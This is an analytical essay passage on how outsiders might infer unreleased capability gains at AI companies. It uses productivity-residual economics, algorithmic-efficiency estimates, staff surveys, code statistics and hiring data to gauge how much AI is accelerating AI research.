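The shortage of computing power came up in ten interviews. Chips that are serving customers can't run experiments, and one researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might achieve as much as $1 million in researchers' salaries. But the shortage is a weaker reason to keep a model secret than it seems, because a company short of chips can release the model and raise its prices until demand falls.

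Copying is a more serious problem. Competitors can train their own models on a better model's answers, which is known as distillation, so a model's output, unlike a sheet of glass, passes on some of the ability that produced it. One interviewee expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and distil it into the cheaper models they sell. If that became normal, the gap between a company's best model and the ones it sells would persist however often it released new models.

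The older theory leaves out safety as a motive. Some of the researchers expected companies to hold models back because they would not trust others to use them responsibly, and Axios later reported similar hesitation over safety at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys covered only competitive advantage, so they can't be used to estimate how often or for how long firms hide things for safety reasons.

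However, researchers in ten interviews said that companies depend too heavily on revenue and investors to keep their best models off the market. A startup founder thought that people overestimate the chance of secrecy, since the leading companies have to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year and show growing sales to get it. Buck argued that competition adds to the pressure because a secret loses its value once a rival sells something just as good.

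Recruitment probably also gives companies a reason to release models, because researchers want to work with the best models and can judge public ones for themselves. But revenue is a stronger reason, because a company can impress recruits just by announcing a famous proof, while it has to put a model on sale to earn money from customers.

A reason to sell also follows from Teece's argument. A researcher at one of the leading companies told Field and colleagues that these firms know far less than their customers about every field except AI. A hospital or a law firm may therefore get more out of a model than its developer could by entering medicine or law. In AI research, though, the developer has the expertise and the equipment. Teece's reasoning suggests that companies will sell general ability readily and be most reluctant to part with whatever helps build the next model.

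The interviews are better evidence about these motives than about what will happen. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found 10 of the 25 participants through personal networks and recommendations. The prediction came from ten of 20 people. Their definition of a research-capable model was also broad enough that GPT-6 Astra probably met it, yet OpenAI put it on sale. So the prediction was too strong if it meant every model that helps with research, but it may still be right about the best model a company has at any given time.

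### Where the comparison with a factory fails

A factory process rarely becomes a product quickly, because the owner has to negotiate licences and the buyer has to build a plant. An AI company already runs the service through which customers reach its models, so it can put a tested model on sale in a day. A competitor's launch may prompt it to do so. An outside estimate of the capability gap can therefore be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Economists studying manufacturing could usually work with yearly figures, because a hidden process would still be hidden the following year.

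The other difference is that a model that helps with AI research may speed up work on its successor, which may then speed up work on the next one. By contrast, a manufacturing process like the tin bath that cuts costs by 10% keeps saving about the same amount as long as the firm's output stays the same. If each of five generations of models made research 20% faster, the company's research would end up about 2.5 times as fast (1.2^5). Cohen and Klepper's reasoning, which ties the value of a process to the firm's current output, would then understate what the company gains by keeping the model to itself.

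Researchers disagree about whether such gains accumulate. Only two of the 25 interviewed clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, and eleven named computing power as a possible limit. If experiments have to wait for chips, a model that writes code faster does not speed up research much, and a hidden model is more like an ordinary factory process. If chips are not the main constraint, a secret that gives a company a small lead this year could give it a much larger one next year.

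## How does a productivity residual reveal a hidden improvement?

An improved process raises a firm's output relative to the workers, machines and materials it uses, even if the firm keeps the process secret. An outsider who can measure the firm's output and inputs can look for output growth that the inputs do not explain, which economists call the productivity residual.

### The subtraction

The calculation starts from a production function, a formula that links what a firm makes to what it uses. A common one is

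Q = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where Q is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is efficiency, meaning how much the firm gets out of given inputs. Nobody can observe A directly. But when quantities multiply, their growth rates add (roughly, for small changes), so

growth of A = growth of Q − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L.

The weights are usually the shares of revenue that go to capital and labour. In a competitive market, a firm hires until the last worker adds only as much revenue as that worker costs, so labour's share of revenue equals its weight in the formula. Statistical agencies mostly use these shares, according to Hall (2011), in *Innovation and Productivity*, while researchers with data on many firms tend to estimate the weights by regression.

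Suppose a firm's output grows by 10% in a year, its capital by 4% and its labour by 2%, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Capital explains 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of the growth and labour 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points, which leaves a residual of 7.4%. Somebody who had never been inside the factory could conclude that it had become 7.4% more efficient, provided that all the numbers were right. (For a real firm the subtraction should also include materials and energy, which Hall puts at about 70% of inputs.)

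In 1957 the economist Robert Solow applied this method to the American economy between 1909 and 1949. Output per hour of work had roughly doubled, and growth in capital explained only an eighth of the increase. Solow attributed the other seven eighths to technical change. Abramovitz had found much the same over a longer period in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (1956). Net output per person roughly quadrupled between the 1870s and the years around 1950, while the combined input of labour and capital per person rose only about 14%.

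Abramovitz called the residual "some sort of measure of our ignorance", since economists knew little about why productivity rises, and he was careful not to call all of it progress. Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, recalls that the pioneers found such large residuals embarrassing. A residual is whatever remains after a subtraction, so any mistake in measuring output, inputs or the weights ends up in it along with the real improvements.

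### What else ends up in the residual

The residual also includes improvements in inputs that go unmeasured. Abramovitz measured labour in hours, although the American workforce had come to include fewer teenagers and old men and had more education and training. If the workers in the example became 3% more skilled and a statistician counted only their hours, 2.1 points of the 7.4% would come from better labour rather than a better process. The error can be much larger for equipment that improves quickly. If a firm's computers have a weight of 0.1 and a dollar buys twice as much computing as it did the year before, measuring the computers by what the firm spends on them will give a residual of about 7% (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07), all of it due to the computer makers.

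Firms also use their inputs more intensively in some years than in others. They keep skilled staff through a slump even when there is too little work, so output rises faster than the payroll when orders recover. Abramovitz could adjust labour for shorter working hours but had no statistics on how long machines ran. If the firm in the example had added an evening shift and run its machines 10% longer, that alone would account for 3 points of its residual. This error tends to reverse itself, and an outsider can reduce it by comparing years when business was about equally good.

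Market power distorts the weights because when a firm charges well above cost, part of its revenue is profit, and labour's share of revenue understates what labour contributes. With prices 25% above cost, workers whose true weight is 0.7 receive only 56% of revenue. If such a firm hires 20% more staff and changes nothing else, its output grows by 14%. An analyst using the revenue share would attribute only 11.2 points of that growth to labour and mistake the other 2.8 points for an efficiency gain. This error is larger when a profitable firm is growing faster.

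Estimating the weights by regression avoids that mistake but introduces another. A manager who finds that a new process works well will usually expand, so staff and output rise together, and the regression attributes some of the gain from the process to the extra staff. Labour's weight then comes out too high and the residual too low. In 1996 Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes published a widely used correction in a study of American makers of telecommunications equipment. They reasoned that if two firms have the same capital and one invests more, its managers probably know that it is more efficient, so economists can use investment as a proxy for efficiency they cannot see. Later versions use purchases of materials or electricity instead, because many plants invest nothing in a given year. All of these corrections assume that managers respond to efficiency and to little else that the economist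 has left out. If a firm invests because it has just won a large customer, the economist will mistake strong demand for a better process.

Developing a process also takes work that accountants do not record as output. Abramovitz complained that conventional figures for capital left out research and training. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later worked out how this omission affects measured productivity over time. Suppose a firm that makes 100 units a year assigns 5% of its staff and machines to developing a new process. Output falls to 95 while measured inputs stay the same, so the residual is −5%. The next year the process is ready, the staff and machines return to production, and output reaches 110. The residual is now almost 16%, although the process improved efficiency by only 10%.

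Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs. Pilkington went through an extreme version when it spent more than a year producing unsaleable glass on its first full-scale float line. An outsider watching the company's residual would have thought it was getting worse at making glass, shortly before it became the best in the world. For the American economy as a whole, the three economists estimated that counting the intangible investment that accompanies computers and software would put productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level.

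### When customers get the gain

All of this assumes that outsiders know how much a firm produces, but they usually know only its revenue. Researchers therefore divide a firm's sales by a price index for its industry and treat the result as output. Productivity calculated this way is called revenue productivity. It mixes efficiency with prices, unlike physical productivity, which is calculated from tons or units.

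Suppose the firm in the example cuts its price by 5% while its competitors keep theirs the same. It still makes 10% more units, but its sales rise only from 100 to 104.5 (110 × 0.95). After subtracting the same 2.6 points for capital and labour, an outsider finds a residual of 1.9% instead of 7.4%. Three quarters of the improvement has gone to customers through the lower price, so the residual misses it. A price cut of just under 7% would pass on the whole saving and leave no residual. Conversely, a firm that merely raises its prices by 5% and loses no customers appears to have become 5% more efficient.

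If every firm in the industry had adopted the new process and cut its price by 5%, the industry's price index would also have fallen by 5%, and dividing revenue by the index would have restored the full 7.4%. Revenue figures are therefore much better at revealing an improvement that has spread through an industry than one a single firm is keeping secret.

However, the price index has to account for improvements in quality. Hall describes studies of American firms in the 1980s that adjusted computer makers' sales for inflation in two ways. With a general price index, 10% more research was associated with 0.3% more output. With an index that accounted for improvements in computers, it was associated with 1.1% more. Research had made computers much cheaper for what they could do, but very little of the benefit had reached the firms as extra revenue.

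Klette and Griliches (1994, final version 1996) measured the effect of price-cutting in Norwegian plants that made metal products, machinery and equipment between 1983 and 1989, in *The Inconsistency of Common Scales Estimators when Output Prices are Unobserved*. Studies based on firms' sales had often suggested that firms become less efficient as they grow. In one of the four industry groups, 10% more labour, energy and materials seemed to bring only about 9.1% more output. Klette and Griliches suspected that growing plants were undercutting their competitors, so their sales rose more slowly than their output.

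They had no prices for individual plants, so they added each industry's sales growth to the calculation. When demand rises across an industry, a plant can sell more without undercutting its competitors. Comparing this growth with growth at competitors' expense let them estimate how much revenue plants gave up by cutting prices. After this correction, 10% more inputs produced 11% more output in the same industry group. The figures for all four groups ranged from 10.6% to 11%.

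They also estimated the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1%, at between −6 and −12. The elasticity determines how much of an improvement is visible in revenue. If a plant becomes 7.4% more efficient and keeps the same inputs, it has 7.4% more to sell. At an elasticity of −6, selling the extra output requires a price cut of about 1.2%, so revenue grows by about 6.2%. Hall gives the visible fraction as (η + 1)/η, where η is the elasticity. That is five sixths at −6 and eleven twelfths at −12, but only half at −2.

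If a Norwegian plant stayed the same size, most of its improvement would have shown up in its productivity residual. But if it expanded by passing its full cost saving on to customers as lower prices, none of the improvement might have shown up. The estimates depend on a fairly simple model of demand, because Klette and Griliches could not observe the price cuts and had to infer them.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, had data on each plant's quantities and prices, rather than having to infer them. They used American manufacturing censuses from 1977 to 1997 and chose eleven products that differ little between plants, including ready-mixed concrete, white bread and block ice. Plants with high physical productivity tended to charge less, with a correlation of −0.54. Revenue productivity had a weak positive correlation with price, of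 0.16. A plant that looked efficient by revenue might therefore just have had customers willing to pay more.

Revenue productivity still accounted for a little over half of the variation in physical productivity between plants, since the correlation between the two was about 0.75. But as Hall notes, it understated how much new entrants added to productivity growth. Hall also mentions a comparison of French and Spanish firms in which using each firm's own prices made no significant difference. The size of the problem evidently depends on the industry, and the evidence from block ice and concrete is not enough to determine it for products without a natural unit. An outsider studying a software company, for example, would first have to decide what counts as one unit of software.

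### Do residuals pick up known innovations?

One way to test the method is to check whether firms that report introducing a new process have higher productivity. Most such studies use firms' answers to official innovation surveys and follow a model that Bruno Crépon, Emmanuel Duguet and Jacques Mairesse published in 1998. Researchers first estimate how much research a firm does from its size, industry and other characteristics. They then estimate how likely a firm with that much research is to introduce a new product or process, and finally how productivity varies with that likelihood. Using estimated rather than reported research helps them include firms that do research informally and do not report it.

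In 2006, Rachel Griffith, Elena Huergo, Jacques Mairesse and Bettina Peters applied a version of the model to manufacturers in France, Germany, Spain and Britain. Process innovation was associated with significantly higher productivity only in France, while product innovation was associated with it in every country except Germany.

This pattern is common. Hall reviewed 25 studies of innovation and productivity, 18 of which used some variant of the model. New products had a fairly consistent effect. At a typical Western European manufacturer, doubling the share of sales that came from new products was associated with about 11% higher revenue productivity. Estimates for new processes were negative in some studies, close to zero in others and positive in a few.

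New processes may still make firms more efficient despite these results. Prices are part of the explanation, since almost all of these studies measure productivity by revenue. A new product can attract customers at the same price or a higher one, while a firm with a cheaper process may pass the savings on to its customers. Price cuts explain weak effects better than negative ones. Hall suggests that the negative estimates may come from firms facing inelastic demand, where a price cut brings in so few extra customers that revenue falls. But such a firm could raise its profits by charging more, so it is hard to see why many firms would stay in that position.

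Hall's alternative explanation, poor measurement, is more convincing for the negative results. The surveys typically ask only whether a firm introduced a new process in the past three years, so a bakery with a new slicing machine and a glassmaker with a new way of making glass would both answer yes. Firms also often introduce new products and processes together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The estimated effect of process innovation tends to be positive when researchers include it alone and negative when they also include product innovation. That change of sign would be strange if the estimates measured the effect of the process.

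Timing is probably not the main problem. Many studies compare innovation and productivity in roughly the same years, when a new process may still be costing more than it saves (the J-curve), but Hall found that studies using earlier innovations had much the same results.

The best evidence that measurement matters comes from Germany, where the survey asks firms how much a new process reduced their costs. Peters, in *Product and Process Innovation Outcome and Firm Performance*, added these savings to the model. Hall reports that they had a large but only marginally significant effect on productivity growth, with an elasticity of 0.14. The finding is encouraging but needs repeating, because no other study in the review had a real measure of the savings. A decade after Hall's review, *Measuring Process Innovation Output* (2022), which examines 25 years of the German data, still described such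 measurement at the firm level as "in its infancy".

An outsider looking for a secret process has a harder task than these researchers, who start from a reported innovation, look for a rise in productivity, and can average over hundreds or thousands of firms. The outsider has to work out what caused a rise at one firm, when a busy year, better-trained staff or a price increase could have produced the same rise.

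### How large an improvement has to be

Ordinary process innovations are fairly small. DZHW's *Share of cost reduction through process innovations*, a table from a German research centre, puts the cost reduction from new processes at between 2.6% and 3.3% for German firms in each year from 2019 to 2023. For firms with at least 1,000 employees, it was between 3.7% and 4.9%. Cost-cutting innovations are also routine at firms of that size. DZHW's *Process innovation rate with cost reduction* shows that about 64% of the largest firms had one, compared with 11 to 15% of all firms with five or more employees. It is therefore unsurprising to find that a large firm has improved some process. If the firm saves 4% every year, those savings are part of its normal growth and won't stand out in the residual.

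What an outsider can hope to find is an unusual jump. How large it must be depends on how much the firm's measured productivity varies anyway. Suppose that for unrelated reasons it varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 5%, independently from year to year. The outsider compares the average for the T years before the new process with the average for the T years after. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/T)%. If the outsider requires the improvement g (in per cent) to be at least twice that, then

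T = 200/g².

Passing on half of the gain to customers halves the visible improvement, which makes the necessary time four times as long.

| Improvement in efficiency | Years needed before and after, prices unchanged | Same, half of the gain passed on to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 2 | 8 |
| 7.4% | 4 | 15 |
| 3% | 23 | 89 |

The 5% is only an illustration, and a large firm with many plants may vary less. At 2.5%, all of these periods would be about a quarter as long, though annual accounts would still make one year the minimum. Comparing the firm with similar ones can also help by removing booms and slumps that affect them all. But extra years do not help with errors that keep growing in the same direction. For example, a steady rise in skills that nobody measures can still look exactly like a better process after ten years.

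The method therefore works well for a large improvement that stays in use for decades, like float glass, but poorly for a series of short-lived ones. With the same 5% variation, an improvement that a firm uses for only one year, which is a long time for an AI model, has to raise measured productivity by about 14% before an outsider can distinguish it from an ordinary good year.

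## What does the residual method say about AI companies?

AI companies improve by far more than 14% a year. By one well-known estimate, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by more than half every year. Outsiders have a harder time measuring what the companies put in.

### Splitting progress into compute and efficiency

The main input is training compute, the number of calculations a company performs to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, relative to a base year. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

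effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Growth in efficiency is therefore growth in effective compute minus growth in training compute. These quantities grow too quickly for ordinary percentages to add up, so the subtraction needs logarithmic growth rates, which is equivalent to dividing one growth factor by the other. If effective compute grows tenfold in a year and training compute grows fourfold, efficiency grows 2.5-fold. An outsider who wrongly believes that training compute grew fivefold will conclude that efficiency only doubled.

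Effective compute also has to be estimated. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) fits a formula that relates a language model's errors to its size, its training data and the passage of time. It finds that better algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, multiplying it by about 2.7 each year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3 to 1.8 times per year. The estimate covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training in which it learns to reason at length and use tools.

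A later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), finds a problem with the subtraction itself, because the measured gains depend strongly on how much compute the models use and which older method they are compared with. For example, if a new training method saves no compute on a small model but 90% on a very large one, a company that adopts it and then scales up will show years of rising efficiency from a single idea. The compute budgets of notable models have grown so steadily, by a factor of about 4.1 a year, that an analyst can easily mistake the effect of scale for the effect of time. A large residual may therefore come partly from more chips and reflect less hidden research than it seems to.

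The residual also shows progress late. METR (2026) points out that this kind of progress becomes visible only once it is part of a finished model. Outsiders must also wait for the model's release, so a jump in the efficiency of public models reflects the tools that a company's researchers were using months earlier, and the researchers probably have better tools by the time outsiders see the jump.

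### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

An analyst can also infer how much AI is helping a company's staff from the company's pace of progress. Cotra (2026) did this in November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, after METR's assessment found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Cotra took no part in that assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

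Let c be the yearly growth in effective compute that used to come from more training compute, and a the growth that came from better efficiency. If progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow k times as fast as before, where

c + ka = 2(c + a), so k = 2 + c/a.

If efficiency used to account for 60% of progress, k is 2 + 40/60, or about 2.7. The rate of efficiency progress has to more than double to make up for compute growth, which has not sped up.

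Researchers find efficiency gains by testing ideas, which takes both their own work and chips to run the experiments. The simplest assumption is the kind of formula that economists use for factories, known as Cobb-Douglas:

research output = labour^b × experiment compute^(1−b).

If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by a factor of k^(1/b). This factor is the labour uplift, or how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. With k at 2.7 and b at 0.5, the uplift is 2.7 squared, or about 7. Cotra was unsure how large the speed-up was and how much of it came from AI, so she used a range of 2 to 3 for k and got an uplift of 4 to 9.

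The answer depends heavily on b and on efficiency's share of progress, and nobody has measured either well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses 0.55 for b and gives 0.3 to 0.7 as a somewhat plausible range. It also assumes that efficiency accounts for two thirds of progress. Older estimates, in which compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year and efficiency by a factor of 2.7, imply a share of about 40%.

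| Efficiency's share of past progress | k | Uplift needed if b = 0.3 | If b = 0.5 | If b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.5 | 65 | 12 | 6 |
| 60% | 2.7 | 26 | 7 | 4 |
| 67% | 2.5 | 21 | 6 | 4 |

Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because ideas get harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs ever more research to hold the new pace. At the old pace, hiring and new chips were enough to cover this. If research effort, meaning labour and compute combined, had to double every year to keep efficiency growing at its old rate, growth 2.7 times as fast would take 2.7 doublings a year. AI would have to supply the other 1.7, and the necessary uplift would climb from 7 to about 13 after three months and about 23 after six. Cotra's adjustment is smaller, though the acceleration probably built up gradually, which would reduce the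 need for an adjustment.

An uplift of 10 is worth much more to a company than ten times the staff, because a larger staff would have to coordinate with each other. Cotra compares the uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. But the calculation can give anything from 4 to 65, so a match is not hard to get.

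The calculation also assumes that compute growth did not change. This seems safe for training compute, since Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The assumption is more doubtful for experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic expanded its research compute in proportion to the uplift, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's tentative 80% to less than half. With the same proportional expansion in Cotra's calculation, labour and experiment compute each need to rise only 2.7 times above their old paths, instead of labour rising 7 times.

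Public spending figures don't settle the question. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes the cost of serving customers, and steady fourfold annual growth would be part of the old trend anyway. The split between research and everything else would be more useful. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how it allocates its compute.

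The estimate is also considerably lower if AI caused only part of the doubling. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets METR's findings as a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, with other causes behind the rest. If efficiency accounts for 60% of progress and b is 0.5, a speed-up of 1.7 times requires an uplift of about 4.7.

### Can faster staff make up for scarce chips?

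In the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling labour always raises research output by the same proportion, however few chips there are to test ideas on. Many AI researchers would disagree. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so even abundant extra brainpower would not speed up progress enormously.

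Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses it in a more general formula for research output:

F = (γC^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where C is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula. When σ is above 1, labour can replace chips fairly easily. When it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back the other, and output has a ceiling that no amount of extra labour can lift.

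With equal weights and no extra compute, the uplift that makes research output rise 2.7 times is:

| σ | Ceiling on research output, as a multiple of the old level | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | None | 5 |
| 1 | None | 7 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Impossible |

The study estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their resources between people and chips in the years up to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. This implies a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. However, experiments on near-frontier models became more expensive because the models grew. When the study measures compute by the number of such experiments a company could run, the estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are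 impossible in the study's model, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two results together cover every row of the table. The data are also weak, because the study had to assume that all four companies always had OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research compute to training compute. The recent acceleration may be better evidence. If progress at Anthropic has doubled, and mostly because of AI's labour, σ can hardly be as low as 0.5, at least with weights like these. Anyone who believes in a strict chip bottleneck has to suppose that Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips, as Tadepalli does, or that METR overestimated AI's contribution.

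In July 2026, METR published a small, direct comparison of how much people and AI agents achieve for the same money. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimates that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then had agents work on the problem autonomously in six runs and looked for the budget at which a human would have made the same progress. After spending more than $10,000, METR put this break-even budget at between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements before falling behind what people could do for the same money.

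Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks its set-up was wasteful. The results are little evidence that public models could replace researchers on such a problem in July. They are also a poor guide to labour uplift at Anthropic, where people direct the agents and have better models.

### Lines of code

AI companies publish figures that seem to measure the uplift more directly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's products and systems, and the company's leadership estimates the share at over 90% when scripts and experimental code are included. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

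Claude's share of the code is, by itself, very weak evidence of how much output has risen. The share is 90% if staff write as much as ever and Claude adds nine times that amount, which raises output tenfold. It is also 90% if Claude writes nine tenths of the code staff used to write and output stays the same.

Code per engineer is a better measure, but Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One reason is that AI tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, although models have changed a lot since.

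When code is easier to produce, people also do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, Anthropic is very unlikely to have assigned anyone to the job for four years, so the fixes were probably worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

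In a similar example from OpenAI, three engineers directing its Codex agents merged about 1,500 batches of changes in five months, or 3.5 per engineer per day, and ended up with around a million lines of code. They started from an empty project, so they had no older code to break. It is also unclear from the total how many lines a human team would have needed for the same product.

Eight times as much code, even if equally useful, would produce less than eight times as much research. Suppose coding used to be half of a researcher's work and AI does not help with the other half. Under Cobb-Douglas, eight times the code then gives a labour uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. With b at 0.5 and no extra chips, efficiency grows 2.8^0.5, or 1.7, times as fast. If efficiency accounts for 60% of progress, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 0.6 × 1.7 + 0.4, or about 1.4. If the code is also 1.8 times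 as wordy, the factor drops to about 1.3.

The work that AI does badly limits the gain further. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail most complex coding tasks for running models. A company with such uneven results will have a lot of code in the areas where agents are good but may still be waiting for the rest.

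OpenAI warns that as automation spreads, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Experiments are closer to research than code is, and the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown significantly since 2025, which may explain some of the extra experiments. More than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

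### Asking the staff

Researchers know how much of their work is valuable, which a count of lines of code doesn't measure. But they may be poor judges of how much AI contributes to that work.

Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff for a February 2026 report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

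In March 2026, 130 employees answered the next survey, a larger one held on Anthropic's internal chat. Their median estimate was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, but Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower.

METR's experiment in early 2025 is the clearest evidence of how wrong such estimates can be. METR randomly decided, task by task, whether 16 open-source developers could use AI. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The gap of roughly 40 percentage points is a more lasting result than the slowdown itself, which may not hold today because the tools were much weaker then and many of the developers had little practice with them.

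METR ran a second experiment in late 2025 but has since become more cautious about the method. People with AI choose different tasks from people without it, so the result depends on whose tasks the experiment uses. As the tools improve, developers in these experiments also lose more time by doing some tasks without AI.

Between February and April 2026 METR instead surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth with AI). A researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate display for some data saves a lot of time but may add little to the project. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Respondents put the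 value gain a year earlier at 1.3 times and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI. The survey suggests that asking about speed can produce a much larger number than asking about value, but it does not measure uplift at Anthropic.

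Redwood Research raised the same problem with Anthropic's fourfold gain, because Anthropic had not published the exact question. "Four times as productive" could mean that AI is as good as having everyone work four times faster, or having four times as many employees, which would be a much smaller gain. It could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which would be a smaller gain still if staff would have skipped some of those tasks without it.

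Only the first meaning is a labour uplift. With b at 0.55, an uplift of 4 would make efficiency grow about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood Research considered an uplift that large very unlikely for Mythos Preview. It guessed about 1.55, which by the same formula would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. It thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4.

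Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it was observing. Redwood Research's formula puts the required uplift at only 5.3. When METR found six months later that progress had roughly doubled, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of about 12. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure was probably lower, and 40 looks much too high. But Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 for the spring may have been too low, since the uplift would have had to more than triple in about half a year to reach 5.3 by October.

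## What do hiring and staffing reveal?

Staff are poor judges of how much AI helps them, but outsiders can also look at whom a company hires, since even a company that keeps a model secret has to advertise most of its jobs. If each researcher now gets several times as much done, the company should need a different workforce.

A company with a more capable unreleased model won't necessarily need fewer people. In economic theory, the same improvement can shrink one firm's workforce and expand another's.

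### Why a hidden improvement can mean more staff

Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, sets out how employment responds to wages. When a firm's wages rise by 1%, its employment changes by

−(1 − s)σ − sη

per cent. Here s is labour's share of costs, σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, and η is the elasticity of demand for the product, written as a positive number. The first term covers the workers a firm replaces with machines. The second covers the sales it loses when it passes the higher cost on to customers.

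A process that makes every worker 1% more productive affects costs like a 1% wage cut, since the firm pays 1% less for the same work. The firm therefore wants (1 − s)σ + sη per cent more work done. But each worker also does 1% more, so the number of workers changes by

sη + (1 − s)σ − 1

per cent. Suppose that labour is half of costs and σ is 0.5. If η is 1, the sum is −0.25, and a process that makes workers 10% more productive cuts the workforce by 2.5%. If η is 3, the sum is 0.75, and the workforce grows by 7.5%. A firm that keeps its price unchanged and pockets the saving sells no more than before, so the term with η disappears and the workforce shrinks by 7.5%.

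In an AI company, chips take the place of machines. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, gives a staff bill that is small beside the company's compute costs of nearly $10 billion a quarter. Labour is about 15% of the two together, though its share of research costs alone may be higher, because much of the compute serves customers. The estimates of σ for AI research range from about zero to 2.58. With labour at 15% of costs, a 10% gain in researchers' productivity would change their number as follows:

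| σ | If η = 1 | If η = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.5% | −5.5% |
| 0.5 | −4.3% | −1.3% |
| 1 | 0% | +3% |
| 2.58 | +13% | +16% |

Whether better AI leads a company to hire more or fewer researchers depends mostly on how well researchers can make up for scarce chips. If they can't, better AI lets the company run the same experiments with fewer people. If they can, the company gets more from each researcher's salary and hires more of them. So an outsider would have to settle the dispute about chip bottlenecks before inferring anything from the number of researchers.

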